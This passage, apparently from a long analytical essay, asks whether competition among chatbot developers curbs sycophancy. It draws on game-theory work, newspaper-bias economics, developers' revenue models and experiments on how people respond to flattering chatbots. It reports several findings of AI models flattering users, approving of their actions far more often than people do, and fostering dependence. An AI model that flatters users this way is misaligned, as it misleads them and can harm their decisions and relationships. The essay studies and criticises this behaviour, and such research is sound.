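Advisers with opposite biases aren't enough unless they also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' values add up to hers, so their biases cancel. But if each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones as innocent, which leaves the judge just unsure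 enough to acquit them. She averages 1.67, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer, instead of the 2 she would get by always being right.

Chatbot developers could easily be in the lawyers' position. If most users consult only one app, a developer has little reason to design its answers around what a rival might tell the same person.

### When the user picks one model

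Collina and colleagues also consider a user who tries all the models and then uses only the one with the highest expected value to her. This is closer to how most people use chatbots, or how an employer signs a contract with one supplier after a trial. The user again loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned model, and this time the proof doesn't depend on how much such a model could teach her. If the best available model fell short by more than 2ε, any provider could win her over by offering a perfectly aligned one, and at least one provider would prefer that result.

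In this version, providers gain nothing from being chosen. Company B profits when the doctor prescribes its drug, even if she was using company A's model at the time. Real chatbot companies compete mainly to be chosen, and the theory leaves this out.

The case for competition could be stronger if companies also compete for customers. If winning a customer is worth more to a company than what it gains from biased advice, it will offer her better advice, even if the companies' biases don't cancel out. But this works only if she can tell which model is better for her. Suppose one chatbot is worth 5 to her and another is worth 4, but the second one's praise leads her to overrate it by 2, so she picks it. The first developer can win her back by making its chatbot more than one point better or, probably at lower cost, by adding some praise of its own.

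Conlon and Schwardmann found that, on tasks with a right answer, their more flattering chatbot reduced people's errors by less than the ordinary one did, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. It also made people more certain of their answers, so a user who judged chatbots by how sure she felt afterwards would choose the worse one. But people gave the flattering version low ratings, which suggests that they weren't judging it only by that feeling. This is encouraging for the view that competition rewards useful models.

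### When every provider gains from the same thing

The drug companies' biases cancel out because a sale for one is a lost sale for the other. Competition may not cancel out flattery in the same way. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. If so, competing companies all have the same incentive to let their models flatter users.

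Suppose someone has been polishing a wedding speech with a chatbot until midnight. Stopping now is worth 4 to her and carrying on is worth 2. Every provider assigns the same values, plus 3 if she carries on. However we weight the providers, their average is 4 for stopping and 5 for carrying on, and adding a constant to both can't change which is higher. The best constant leaves ε at 1.5. The theorem then guarantees only that she will lose no more than 3 points, which is more than the 2 she could lose by carrying on. Adding more providers with the same bonus would not improve this guarantee.

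One provider without that bonus would be enough to restore the guarantee, because all the weight could go on that provider. So the theory can hold even if other providers aren't honest, as long as one company does well when the user does well, and users either consult that company or can recognise that it is better.

Collina and colleagues suggest that their condition can also be met if every developer aims at what users want and errs at random, because the errors will tend to average out. For a problem with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, their formula shows that 415 independent models are enough to be 95% sure of getting ε down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer might be enough, but the chatbot market has only a handful of leading developers, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. The three research models that Yang and colleagues tested all became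 more prone to social sycophancy at the same stage of training, which looks more like a shared error than a random one.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether combining models gets closer to human values than the best single model does. They gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions to rate films as an average viewer would, then compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The best weighted combination had about 75% less error than the best single version, but giving all 100 versions equal weight did worse than the best single version. In another test, which used nine language models and Americans' answers to opinion surveys, the best combination again beat the best single model.

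These results support the idea that different models' errors can partly offset each other. They are little evidence about flattery, because the models were rating films or answering survey questions and had no user to please. The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider helped her significantly in most cases, so competition can work with only a few companies if the condition holds.

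Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is idealised. They assume that the user draws the correct conclusions from everything she hears, and that the providers find the game's equilibrium, which would be very hard to compute. They also assume that models stay fixed while people learn how they behave, which is reasonable for a model that is expensive to retrain but not for Cursor's coding model, which can change every five hours.

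### What newspapers suggest

Economists have argued for years about whether competition makes newspapers more accurate. Their two best-known models reach different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about what readers want.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) assumes that customers want the truth but aren't sure which sources are good. A sensible customer will think better of a source that agrees with her, because she thinks she is probably right and good sources usually are too. This gives firms a reason to slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though everyone can end up worse off.

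A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work for a chatbot. A user is 80% sure that a used car is a good buy. She thinks her chatbot is either an expert that is always right or a dud that answers at random, with a 50% chance of each. The car is in fact a bad buy, and the chatbot has enough information to tell her so. The table shows her updated estimate of the chance that the chatbot is an expert.

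| Chatbot's answer | If she never learns the truth | If she learns the car was bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Good buy" | 62% | 0% |
| "Bad buy" | 29% | 67% |

If the user never learns the truth, the chatbot loses much of her trust by answering honestly, even if she is neither vain nor foolish. If she is certain to learn it, the honest answer earns much more trust than the dishonest one. The two answers earn equal trust on average when she has about a 33% chance of learning the truth.

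Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that news outlets will be less biased when customers get independent evidence about what happened. A rival outlet can supply that evidence, and they find that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce bias. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* describes research by Gentzkow and others on how partisan American newspapers covered a political scandal. Republican papers eventually reported as many of the key facts as their rivals, because they feared losing credibility once readers learned the truth elsewhere.

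Sendhil Mullainathan, who later co-wrote the potato-chip paper with Kleinberg, reached a gloomier conclusion with Andrei Shleifer in 2005. In their model, readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs. If all readers lean the same way, competing newspapers lean that way too. If readers disagree, each paper slants towards one group's views, often to an extreme. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* quotes their conclusion that competition lowers prices but "does not reduce, and may even exaggerate, media bias". They also find that someone who read all the papers could still piece together a balanced account.

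Chatbots meet Gentzkow and Shapiro's conditions for only some questions. Users find out at once if code doesn't work, and within months if a car is bad. But someone who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister may never find out. On questions like that, the chance of learning the truth could be far below a third, and a chatbot would earn more trust by agreeing with her.

She could ask a second chatbot, but this may help less than reading a second newspaper. A newspaper prints the same story for everyone, so papers with different readers have different slants. A sycophantic chatbot favours whoever is asking. Two of them would favour her over her sister, or her sister over her if the sister asked. Mullainathan and Shleifer's consolation then no longer applies, because every source she consults has the same bias.

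Rozado found that some chatbots flatter much less than others. If so, a second opinion is still worth having, because a user who compared several chatbots would sometimes run into disagreement.

### What ChatGPT users do about flattery

Every version of this argument depends partly on whether users notice flattery and what they do next. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* offers some evidence from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The researchers took 73 search terms from academic papers on sycophancy, because many users wouldn't know the word itself. They kept 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, with 140,416 comments, by a total of 54,014 people. They read some of these closely to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

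| Theme | Estimated share of discussion |
|---|---|
| Serious concern about sycophancy | 9.46% |
| Positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour | 9.96% |
| Custom prompts or instructions to reduce it | 7.97% |
| Worries about addiction | 1.4% |
| Loss of trust | 1.29% |

Approval was about as common as concern. Many who approved were dealing with trauma, loneliness or poor mental health, and some said the chatbot's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. If they would still say so on reflection, some of what researchers count as sycophancy helped them. The researchers warn that such users may also be the most likely to become dependent on it.

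Some users behaved much as the case for competition predicts. They gave Claude or Gemini the same prompt they had given ChatGPT and found that those chatbots criticised work ChatGPT had praised. One person said ChatGPT approved every deliberately weak startup idea they gave it. This person wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge bad reasoning, and reported switching to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had called an offensive joke rude.

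Others kept the same chatbot but changed how they used it. They skipped past the compliments, asked questions that gave no hint of the answer they wanted, or pretended to be someone else, which is sensible if a chatbot favours whoever is asking. Some stopped using AI for emotional support or companionship and kept it for practical tasks. The researchers give no figures for how many switched or withdrew.

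Users can work around a model's flattery instead of switching to a competitor, which weakens the argument that the market will punish it. Someone who writes custom instructions to make ChatGPT blunter still counts as a retained customer, and the developer would have to read those instructions to learn that the user disliked the default behavior.

Users can also discover a model's flaws too late for the discovery to help them. One user kept working on a project because of ChatGPT's praise, then lost all motivation on realising that the praise meant little. The user may have trusted OpenAI somewhat less as a result, but had already done the work.

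The percentages in the table are rough. The search terms included general words such as "letter", "press" and "conversation", so the dataset probably contains a lot of discussion unrelated to flattery. Word lists can also misclassify sarcasm or miss complaints in unusual language. Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public, which probably makes them better at spotting flattery and getting around it.

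People with strong feelings about ChatGPT are also more likely to post about it than people who find it fine, and someone who left for a rival may have stopped reading the forum. Most importantly, anyone who took the flattery for an honest opinion had no reason to complain about it, so the posts can't show how often users fail to notice flattery.

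## The view that it depends on who pays and what they can check

On a third view, AI models compete in several markets, and each favours different traits. An engineer whose employer pays for every request and a student on a free plan may use the same chatbot, but they give its developer different reasons to improve it. On this view, flattery is likely to spread where the developer earns more from longer use and customers can't judge the answers. Useful models are likely to win where customers can check the work, or where longer use earns the developer nothing.

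### What one more message is worth

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the developer 1 cent to answer. If she sends 500 messages, the developer keeps $15. If she sends 1,000, it keeps only $10. But if the developer also shows her ads worth 2 cents a message, her second 500 messages earn it $5 instead of losing it $5. The table adds two other ways of charging, again with invented numbers.

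| How the developer earns money | Profit at 500 messages | Profit at 1,000 messages | Effect of the second 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $15 | $10 | −$5 |
| $20 subscription plus ads | $25 | $30 | +$5 |
| Ads alone | $5 | $10 | +$5 |
| 3 cents a message | $10 | $20 | +$10 |

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, tempting offers could double the length of a session and leave the user with no benefit. A developer that charges a flat fee would then pay twice as much to answer the user's messages and have a less satisfied customer. A developer funded by ads would earn twice as much from each session for as long as the user kept coming back.

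Payment per use rewards the developer even more for extra messages, but the customer sees the bill and can ask whether those messages were worth it, while someone looking at ads gets no bill. Metering still gives the developer a reason to let a model take twenty steps on a job that needs ten. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* notes that customers are using more tokens (the chunks of text by which companies meter use) per task and that this raises Anthropic's revenue.

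Business contracts can charge a flat fee or by usage, but unlike in consumer plans, the employer pays and its staff use the model. The manager who signs the contract hasn't been flattered by the chatbot in daily use, and can test several suppliers on the same tasks. But if she decides by asking her staff which one they like, their taste for flattery will affect the choice.

### Why a subscriber renews

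Developers that charge a subscription can still gain from engagement, because heavier users may stay subscribed for longer. Suppose the subscriber who sends 500 messages has an 80% chance of renewing each month. She stays for five months on average and brings in $75. If the subscriber who sends 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of renewing, he stays for ten months on average and brings in $100, even though he costs more to serve. He brings in more than she does whenever his chance of renewing is above about 87%.

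A subscriber pays the same fee whether he renews because the chatbot saves him hours of work or because he has grown attached to it. Companion apps sell subscriptions to people who come for the relationship itself, so a flat fee can reward attachment directly.

Flat-fee subscriptions can also bring in more money from heavy users. According to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*, subscribers who reach Claude's usage limits can move to a pricier plan or pay for more usage. And advertising didn't cause the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which came out more than nine months before OpenAI put any ads in ChatGPT.

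### When the customer can't check

Economists use the term credence goods for goods and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying them. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part would have worked just as well. A seller of such goods can therefore sell people the wrong thing without losing them as customers.

Code is usually much easier to check, because a programmer can run tests on it. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Code that passes may still have a security hole, or be so tangled that the next programmer has to rewrite it.

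Personal advice is closer to the mechanic's repair, because the user can't easily check whether it was good. Suppose a chatbot encourages someone to take a job in another city, and she takes it. She can't know how the year would have gone if she had stayed. If she is miserable, the cause could be the job, the city or a bad winter, and the chatbot's advice may have been reasonable given what it knew.

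The developer could learn more than she can. It could run an A/B test and ask users six months later how their decisions had turned out. No single user would know whether her advice had been good, but the averages might show which version gave better advice. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was working on measuring usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". That would help with credence goods, provided the company gave long-term usefulness priority over immediate reactions when the two conflicted.

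A customer's ability to check answers matters more under some ways of charging than others. Suppose a pleasing but wrong answer leads to ten more messages, but costs the developer $1 of future profit if the customer finds out. At the same prices as before, the pleasing answer pays only if her chance of finding out is low enough.

| How the developer earns money | Immediate gain from the pleasing answer | It pays if her chance of finding out is |
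|---|---|---|
| Subscription | −10 cents | never low enough |
| Subscription, if the answer makes her 1 percentage point more likely to renew for a month | +5 cents | below 5% |
| Ads alone | +10 cents | below 10% |
| 3 cents a message | +20 cents | below 20% |

Metered payment creates the strongest temptation in this example. If businesses that pay by the meter get honest work, it is probably because they can check it. A company that paid by the meter for advice it couldn't check, such as advice on long-term strategy, would have much less protection.

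### How the companies earn their money

Anthropic's market comes closest to the kind where, on this view, useful models should win. Digiday reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with $13.1 billion, or about 80%, coming from usage fees and the rest from subscriptions. Morningstar's analyst also puts the share from business customers at roughly 80%, but that figure divides revenue by who pays, not how they pay.

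A few very large buyers provide much of the revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites data from the spending-management firm Ramp showing that the top 1% of business customers provide 80% of business revenue at both companies. Customers that size can afford to test models properly. Many of Anthropic's can also cut their usage or leave at short notice, according to Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*.

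OpenAI has been moving in the same direction. At the start of 2026, about 60% of its revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses. By August, finance chief Sarah Friar had told shareholders that businesses provided most of it, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese report relaying CNBC. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business* reports that in October she described the business as roughly evenly split. Businesses probably provide slightly more than half of the revenue.

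A company can earn most of its money from customers who check its models' work and still choose its models based on the reactions of people who don't. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). So when OpenAI tests a new version on randomly chosen ChatGPT users, more than nine in ten of them will be non-paying, unless it deliberately picks more subscribers.

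Google and Meta have large advertising businesses behind their assistants. Google sells subscriptions to Gemini, but it also profits from a rival's model, because it owns a stake in Anthropic and resells Claude through its cloud service (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from ads, according to a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026). In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise the posts and ads it shows them elsewhere. An assistant can therefore earn advertising money without displaying ads itself, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell what its developer gains from a longer chat.

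### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on the free plan or the cheap Go plan. According to its *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

By October, OpenAI had launched or was about to launch ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had tried the service, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that only about 60,000 were active early that month. It also describes how the ads have become less conspicuous. They first appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top. The latest design has no box, and the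 label sits off to one side.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is still small, at about 2% of the $50 billion annual rate that Friar gave for the whole company a month later. Spread over ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, it comes to about a dollar each per year. At the 2 cents a message in the example above, a dollar would cover 50 messages, which a keen user can send in a day. The average is higher among users who see ads, because OpenAI doesn't show them to everyone, but these figures suggest that ads have not yet given the company much reason to prolong conversations.

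OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, one system writes the answer while a separate one, with its own models and code, looks for an ad to put below it. The article includes no independent confirmation, but if OpenAI's account is accurate, a shoe company can't pay to have ChatGPT recommend its shoes.

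Separating the ad system from the model that writes the answers doesn't prevent selection for engagement. OpenAI could keep the two completely apart and still, when choosing between candidate models, prefer the one whose users send more messages and so see more ads. The answers would change even though no advertiser had influenced them. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is mildly reassuring about how people feel about the ads, but the report came within two months of launch, and we can't use it to predict what later models will be like.

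One of OpenAI's rules weakens the incentive where it could do the most harm. During the test, the company has not allowed ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. A long conversation about a user's depression therefore costs OpenAI money and earns no ad revenue at the time. It could still lead to ad revenue later, if the comfort the user found makes them more likely to come back and ask about something like running shoes, where ads are allowed.

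### Promises about ads and time spent

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" in 2024. The company announced them in January 2026, and its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) pledges, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The Advisor Perspectives commentary says this promise looks the hardest to keep.

The pledge does not cover return visits. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It also wrote that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Ten short visits can carry as many ads as one long one, so OpenAI could keep its pledge and still favour models that people open out of habit.

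In the same statement, OpenAI introduced pop-up reminders suggesting a break during long sessions. The reminders cost it little at the time, because it saved money when free users logged off. Whether OpenAI keeps them will be more informative now that ads can make long sessions profitable.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads clearly separated from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, surroundings and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

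This is a sound argument about ads, but Anthropic also claims that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. Anthropic gets four-fifths of its revenue from usage fees, so it also has an incentive to increase usage. Digiday writes that its growth depends on "getting people to lean on Claude harder". Customers can check the work and cut their spending, which may limit the effect of that incentive.

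The pledge is also good marketing, and Anthropic advertised it during the Super Bowl. So far it hasn't obviously cost the company anything. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against about $10 billion for OpenAI. That is some evidence against the claim that developers who hold back lose to those who don't, although most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, which would have paid for Claude directly even without the pledge.

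Investors could change Anthropic's mind about ads. The company went public in November 2026, and its announcement of the decision on ads left room to revisit it, with a promise to explain any change. Digiday's article on Wall Street's likely demands notes that Netflix refused ads for years, then introduced an ad-supported plan in 2022 after losing subscribers. It also quotes the advertising specialist Shirley Marschall, who expects that once Claude recommends products to shoppers, retailers will offer to pay to be included.

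### When one model serves every market

Different markets often share the same model, but this view assumes that each gets its own. A developer may train one expensive model and sell it to programmers, students and lonely people.

In the earlier example of a developer choosing among twenty candidates, consumers who are poor judges and enjoy flattery (a = 0.2, b = 0.5) produced gains of 0.3 in helpfulness and 0.8 in flattery. Suppose business customers are good judges and don't care about flattery (a = 1, b = 0). Choosing for them alone would raise helpfulness by 1.3 and leave flattery unchanged. If the developer averages the two groups' scores and releases one model to everybody, with the same noise as before, helpfulness rises by 0.9 and flattery by 0.4. Consumers get a more helpful and less flattering model than their own choices would have produced, while businesses get a less helpful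 one.

So the view can hold even when businesses and individuals share a model, but much then depends on how much weight the developer gives each group. Anthropic can't ignore individuals even though businesses provide most of its money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its filing, meaning that people who like Claude at home go on to recommend it at work. A model that people enjoy using at home can therefore win its developer a contract with their employer, even if the employer pays only for code.

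Developers can also separate the markets again by fine-tuning a terse coding assistant and a warm chat assistant from the same base model. The chat assistant would then not benefit from the programmers' higher standards. OpenAI may move towards this. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo that the company would sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers before bringing them to everyone, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*.

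### Growth in users as a goal in itself

A company may chase engagement under any revenue model, because free users might subscribe later and a large audience impresses investors. OpenAI offered free chats without ads for more than three years, even though it lost money on every one of those messages. It has set internal targets for user growth, and until recently its staff treated the number of weekly users as a leading measure of success.

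Brockman's memo replaced that measure with revenue. He wrote that the company should prefer spending that would bring more expected revenue in one region over spending that would attract more users in another. This suggests that user numbers matter less as a company gets closer to selling shares to the public, when investors can look at its accounts.

A company can become less interested in user numbers and still care about engagement. Mint reports that OpenAI will rely more on both subscriptions and ads. When a free user might subscribe, the company does best by showing her how useful the better models are, but it can earn money from users who will never subscribe only through ads, and they see more ads the longer they stay.

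## Do people choose the more flattering model?

A chatbot's developer gains from flattery only if people want it, regardless of who pays for the chatbot. Experiments on whether people do want it seem to conflict. In some, people favoured a chatbot that took their side, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less flattering of two versions. But the researchers used different chatbots and conversation topics, so both results could be right.

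### Approval or disapproval

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often chatbots side with their users. They tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, came out as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026.

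The measure was the share of replies that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, out of those that explicitly approved or disapproved.

| What the models responded to | People's approval rate | Models' average approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
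| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature | no comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. The captions give each model's figure as a difference from the human rate, and the gaps of 48 and 51 points average about 49. The 49% figure can't be a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

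However, the typical model's 87% approval rate covers only replies that took an explicit side, and most didn't. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted, so explicit approval made up roughly a quarter of all replies. The models still approved far more often than people under other ways of counting reported in Cheng and colleagues' preprint.

The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of flattery. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster, and the models had to give a verdict without explanation. A model that chose verdicts at random would also have cleared about half of these posters. The models often disagreed with the crowd, but some of those disagreements could be due to poor judgement rather than flattery.

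The researchers then tested how people react to approval. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit and were told in a reply that they were either right or in the wrong. In another experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

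The table shows how much approval changed people's answers on a seven-point scale.

| Question | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Were you in the right? | +2.07, +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Are you willing to repair the relationship? | −1.34, −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the reply? | +0.64, +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you come back with similar questions? | +0.83, +0.96 | +0.61 |

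People also trusted the approving version more. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

Many people didn't realise that the chatbot had taken their side from the start. They called the approving version "objective" and "fair". According to the preprint, people were about as likely to mention objectivity whichever version they had used. This supports the claim that people can mistake pleasant advice for good advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it, but the reply still influenced them just as much.

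These ratings are weaker evidence of demand for flattery than they look, because Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with one that condemned whatever the user had done. The approving chatbot backed users about as often as commercial ones do, but no company sells the condemning kind. The researchers had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to the reply that said they were not in the wrong, even though the crowd had judged that they were. The experiment with real conflicts is weaker evidence that people prefer flattery, because the disapproving chatbot had to judge users to be in the wrong before hearing their stories. Some of those users had probably behaved well, and they would have been right to rate its advice as poor.

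### Agreement or neutrality

Two of the same researchers then helped run experiments that did include a neutral chatbot. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built three versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. GPT-4o added approval to the neutral replies without being instructed to, so the researchers had to use a language model to remove it in a second pass.

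In the most directly relevant experiment, 500 people each described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They had three short exchanges with each of three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. The paper's test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% picked the other two.

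The people who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Three exchanges are too few to find out whether advice works, and asking people which chatbot they would like to keep talking to encourages them to think about whose company they enjoy. A different chatbot might have won if they had been asked whose advice they would follow. But a developer that counts messages measures something very close to which chatbot people want to keep talking to. About 45% of people chose a chatbot that didn't take their side, so a less flattering product could still find plenty of customers.

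A separate experiment with 391 people helps explain the choice. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support, and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued, than others rated the neutral version. For practical information and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be chance. People in another group had said they valued emotional support and recognition more from friends and family than from an AI. Stated preferences were therefore a poor guide to how people rated a chatbot after using it.

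### Three weeks of agreement

People might enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that approval could do harm.

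People felt more understood as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. They also rated conversations with the sycophantic version as more helpful and felt better after them. A developer that asked these users whether the model was helpful would have concluded that the sycophantic version was more useful.

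By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends or family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than for users of the neutral version. Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers planned the social satisfaction comparison in advance, but only as an exploratory one, so it needs repeating.

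Another of their experiments, with 1,099 people, casts doubt on how to read Cheng's results. Talking with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more than talking with the neutral one did, nor did it make them worse at seeing that person's side. Perhaps much of the difference between Cheng's two groups arose because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves. The two teams asked different questions, so this is a guess, but it is a good reason to repeat Cheng's measures with a neutral chatbot.

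### Today's flattery or more of it

Conlon and Schwardmann took a chatbot similar to those already on the market and asked whether people wanted it to be more flattering. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the tasks paid real money based on participants' choices.

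Each time, people first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one. The flattering chatbot differed only in having an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

On average, 62% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised supported the way the person was leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version.

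To see whether the chatbots pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the researchers split them by their initial leaning and compared the two sides' final choices:

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Here "up" might mean sending the stranger a lot of money and "down" sending little or none. A chatbot that makes everyone surer of their first thought should widen the gap. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot. It was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth, after a talk with the ordinary chatbot, and almost unchanged after a talk with the more flattering version.

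Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The most likely explanation is that even a chatbot that mostly agrees with you will mention something you had overlooked. If four of every ten points it makes don't support your first thought, those four may change your mind more than the other six, which you had probably already considered.

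After each chat, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. They knew that this choice would take effect for one participant in a hundred. The researchers also randomly varied the model behind the chatbot, so the effect of flattery can be compared with the effect of changing the model.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of more flattery | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
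|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

The fall in demand is only weak evidence that people disliked the extra flattery (p < 0.10). But the standard error is 0.8 points, so the result is hard to reconcile with a rise of more than a small fraction of a point. In these tasks, people didn't want more flattery than they already had. Using a newer model changed demand about three times as much as the extra flattery did, which supports the view that competition rewards useful models.

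People also wanted a chatbot most for tasks where it could help. Before some chats, they could say whether they would rather have one for the current task or save it for a later one. They asked for it more often for complicated tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less often for moral ones. People who used AI at least weekly were no easier to push towards their first thought than other people, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more for them.

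A difference of 1.5 points is too small for any one user to notice, but a developer could easily detect it. If it tested two versions on a million people, half on each, the standard error would be about a tenth of a point. A slight preference for or against extra flattery would then be enough to decide which version the developer released.

### Are chatbots becoming more sycophantic?

If users reward flattery, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend in 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They sent the models the 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task.

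All 54 models gave more reasons for the side the user leaned toward than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as its more flattering version. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but this could be chance (p = 0.136). If the trend continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering version.

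This is still compatible with Rozado's finding that GPT-4.1 flattered more than GPT-3.5. Sycophancy may have risen in the early years and then levelled off, which would explain a rise between an early model and a later one but hardly any among recent releases.

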